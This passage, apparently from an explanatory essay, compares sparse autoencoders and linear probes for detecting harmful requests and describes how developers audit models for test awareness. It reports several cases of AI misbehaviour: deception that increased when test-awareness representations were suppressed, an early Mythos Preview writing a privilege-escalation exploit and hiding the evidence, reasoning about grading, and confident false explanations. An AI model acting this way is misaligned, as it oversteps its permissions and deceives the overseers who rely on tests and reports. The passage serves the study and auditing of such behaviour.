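Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Asking the model worked at least as well as any tool when its answers were truthful, and relevance patching helped most when they weren't. This method uses gradients to estimate how much the model's answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

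Zhong and colleagues also worked out why the other tools failed. Scores from sparse autoencoders and similar tools mostly reflected which properties the input mentioned, and were almost unrelated to whether the rule used those properties. Probes of chess networks have the same limitation.

Filan wanted people to be able to predict a Go program's responses, and the goal here was similar. Knowing which properties mattered improved predictions by a modest three to five points. That wasn't enough for the most complicated rules, which used just four properties, and on which every method was right only about 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

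### Detecting harmful requests

A different goal is to recognise when a user is asking for help with something harmful. This was the main test that led Google DeepMind to lose enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected a detector built from a few readable features to rely on the right concepts, and so to handle unfamiliar requests better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation.

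They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 requests to Gemma, a Google language model. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for a word count of that text. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

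The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on new ones. No single feature could properly separate even the training requests. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests, partly because the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new requests than the original probe.

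The features also helped the researchers find flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before the final comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks, so some of its success was due to the features.

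The probe showed that Gemma's activations contain enough information to identify harmful requests, but not how Gemma recognises harm or whether it uses that information. That was enough to sort requests like these. Marks argues that people who use a probe only to classify, and never study the direction it found, aren't doing interpretability. On that view, the experiment's goal required no understanding of the network.

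He also thinks it was a poor test of sparse autoencoders, because a detector limited to a few concepts might do no better than a probe even if the autoencoder were perfect. Another commenter in the discussion with Marks pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one people used to label the requests. A probe trained on those labels will detect the labelers' concept, so someone who wants to predict when the model will refuse a request would do better to learn the model's own concept.

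A detector with an excellent score can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will catch 99 harmful requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 100 will be right. That may be accurate enough to choose which conversations a second, slower system should check, but it is not accurate enough to justify closing someone's account.

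### Other results for and against sparse features

Most other results are consistent with those of Smith and colleagues. In a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting flawed data. They also report in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that probes built on sparse features don't consistently perform best in difficult conditions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports no clear gain from these features in detecting deception, though they helped some probes in one setting. According to *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), sparse features can also pick up accidental regularities in the training data, much as the question-mark feature did.

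The exceptions suggest where sparse features may be useful. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) considers a detector that is given only safe examples and must flag anything unlike them. Using sparse features raised one method's average score from 0.692 to 0.806 on the larger models tested. A linear probe can't be used for this task because it needs both safe and unsafe examples. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that sparse features were far better than ordinary activations at detecting faults in a deliberately corrupted reward model. These results are for particular tasks and don't overturn the earlier comparison, in which researchers had plenty of labelled examples of what they were looking for.

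Linear probes can fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses an artificial example with three concepts. In training, the first appears with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third never appear together. When a network has to store more concepts than it has activations, both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail on the missing pair. A real detector may have the same difficulty with a familiar kind of harm in a familiar disguise if it has never seen the two together.

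### Internal evidence before a release

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and how it behaved in safety tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can look for signs of this in what the model writes, but it might recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic therefore also looks at activations. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how researchers searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, for unspoken signs that it thought it was being tested, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changed. The intervention can be as simple as adding or subtracting one direction in the activations, which worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's earlier work on a Claude Sonnet model, cited in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic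 Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

The most worrying result concerned Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased its deceptive behaviour more than the same intervention had in other recent models. This was enough to show that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on activations associated with recognising them, so ordinary test scores might be too favourable. It wasn't enough to show how often the model would deceive people in real use. The suppressed representations might also carry some of the model's general caution, or the intervention might produce activations that never occur naturally.

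Repeating a range of tests after suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can help researchers interpret the effects. One Anthropic system card lists tests of deception, flattery and biology knowledge in its section on this intervention. If the model's biology score fell, the intervention had probably damaged it, but if the score rose, the model might have been holding back.

Anthropic also looks inside its models for problems during training. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, says that an automated system used sparse features for ideas such as deception and distress to monitor samples of the model's training. Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary English. One network turns a list of activations *h* into text, and a second produces a reconstruction *ĥ* from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared difference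 between *h* and *ĥ*, so the first network learns to write text that carries information about the activations.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports two uses of this tool in Anthropic's audits. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, the tool found cases where the model seemed to be thinking about how its work would be graded, although neither the request nor the answer mentioned grading. In the second case, an early version of Mythos Preview wrote an exploit to get higher permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence, and the tool described the model as trying to avoid detection. The removal was already visible in the model's actions, so the tool added a suggested motive.

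These descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number by adding a short stage of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Another language model judged which statements were true, but it could check only claims about the text the model under study was reading. Claims about motive are much harder to check. With more of the ordinary training, the descriptions became less useful on some tests even while the reconstructions kept improving. Nanda's team had the same problem with sparse autoencoders.

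Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions show why a model made a mistake. They gave a small model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then checked whether it changed its wrong answers when they removed the hint. None of their improvements to the tool made it clearly better at identifying the answers that depended on the hint. They cite another study in which such tools were no better than reading the transcript for predicting how a prompt change would affect behaviour. A description like "trying to avoid detection" is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough to establish what the model would do elsewhere.

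Anthropic released Opus 4.7 despite its own finding, so internal evidence was at most one of several considerations. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes the company's overall verdict that the next model's risk was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's thoroughness but argues that it underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, which may share the same blind spots. It argues that some of the card's conclusions are too confident, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

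### What games provide and language doesn't

Researchers have no list of the true features of any large trained network, whether it plays chess or writes text. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data made from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

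But in a game, researchers can at least check claims about the position. The rules determine whether a move gives checkmate, and Stockfish can score hundreds of thousands of positions for king safety. Wang and colleagues could train an adversary against KataGo because ordinary code counted the points at the end of each game. No comparable check can determine whether a language model's answer is deceptive. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to decide whether an auditor's guess about a model's behaviour was right, which was possible only because they had planted that behaviour and knew what it was.

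One advantage of studying language models is that people already have words for concepts such as flattery and deception, while the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had no names for them. Auditors can search for these familiar concepts by name and ask the model about them. However, a fluent answer is easy to believe even when it's wrong. A chess network can't produce a false reason for its move, but some of Zhong and colleagues' models gave confident explanations of a rule they weren't using.

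A language model can also recognise that researchers are testing it, because the wording of their prompts may reveal this. A Go network can't, since its input for a given position is the same in a test as in a match.
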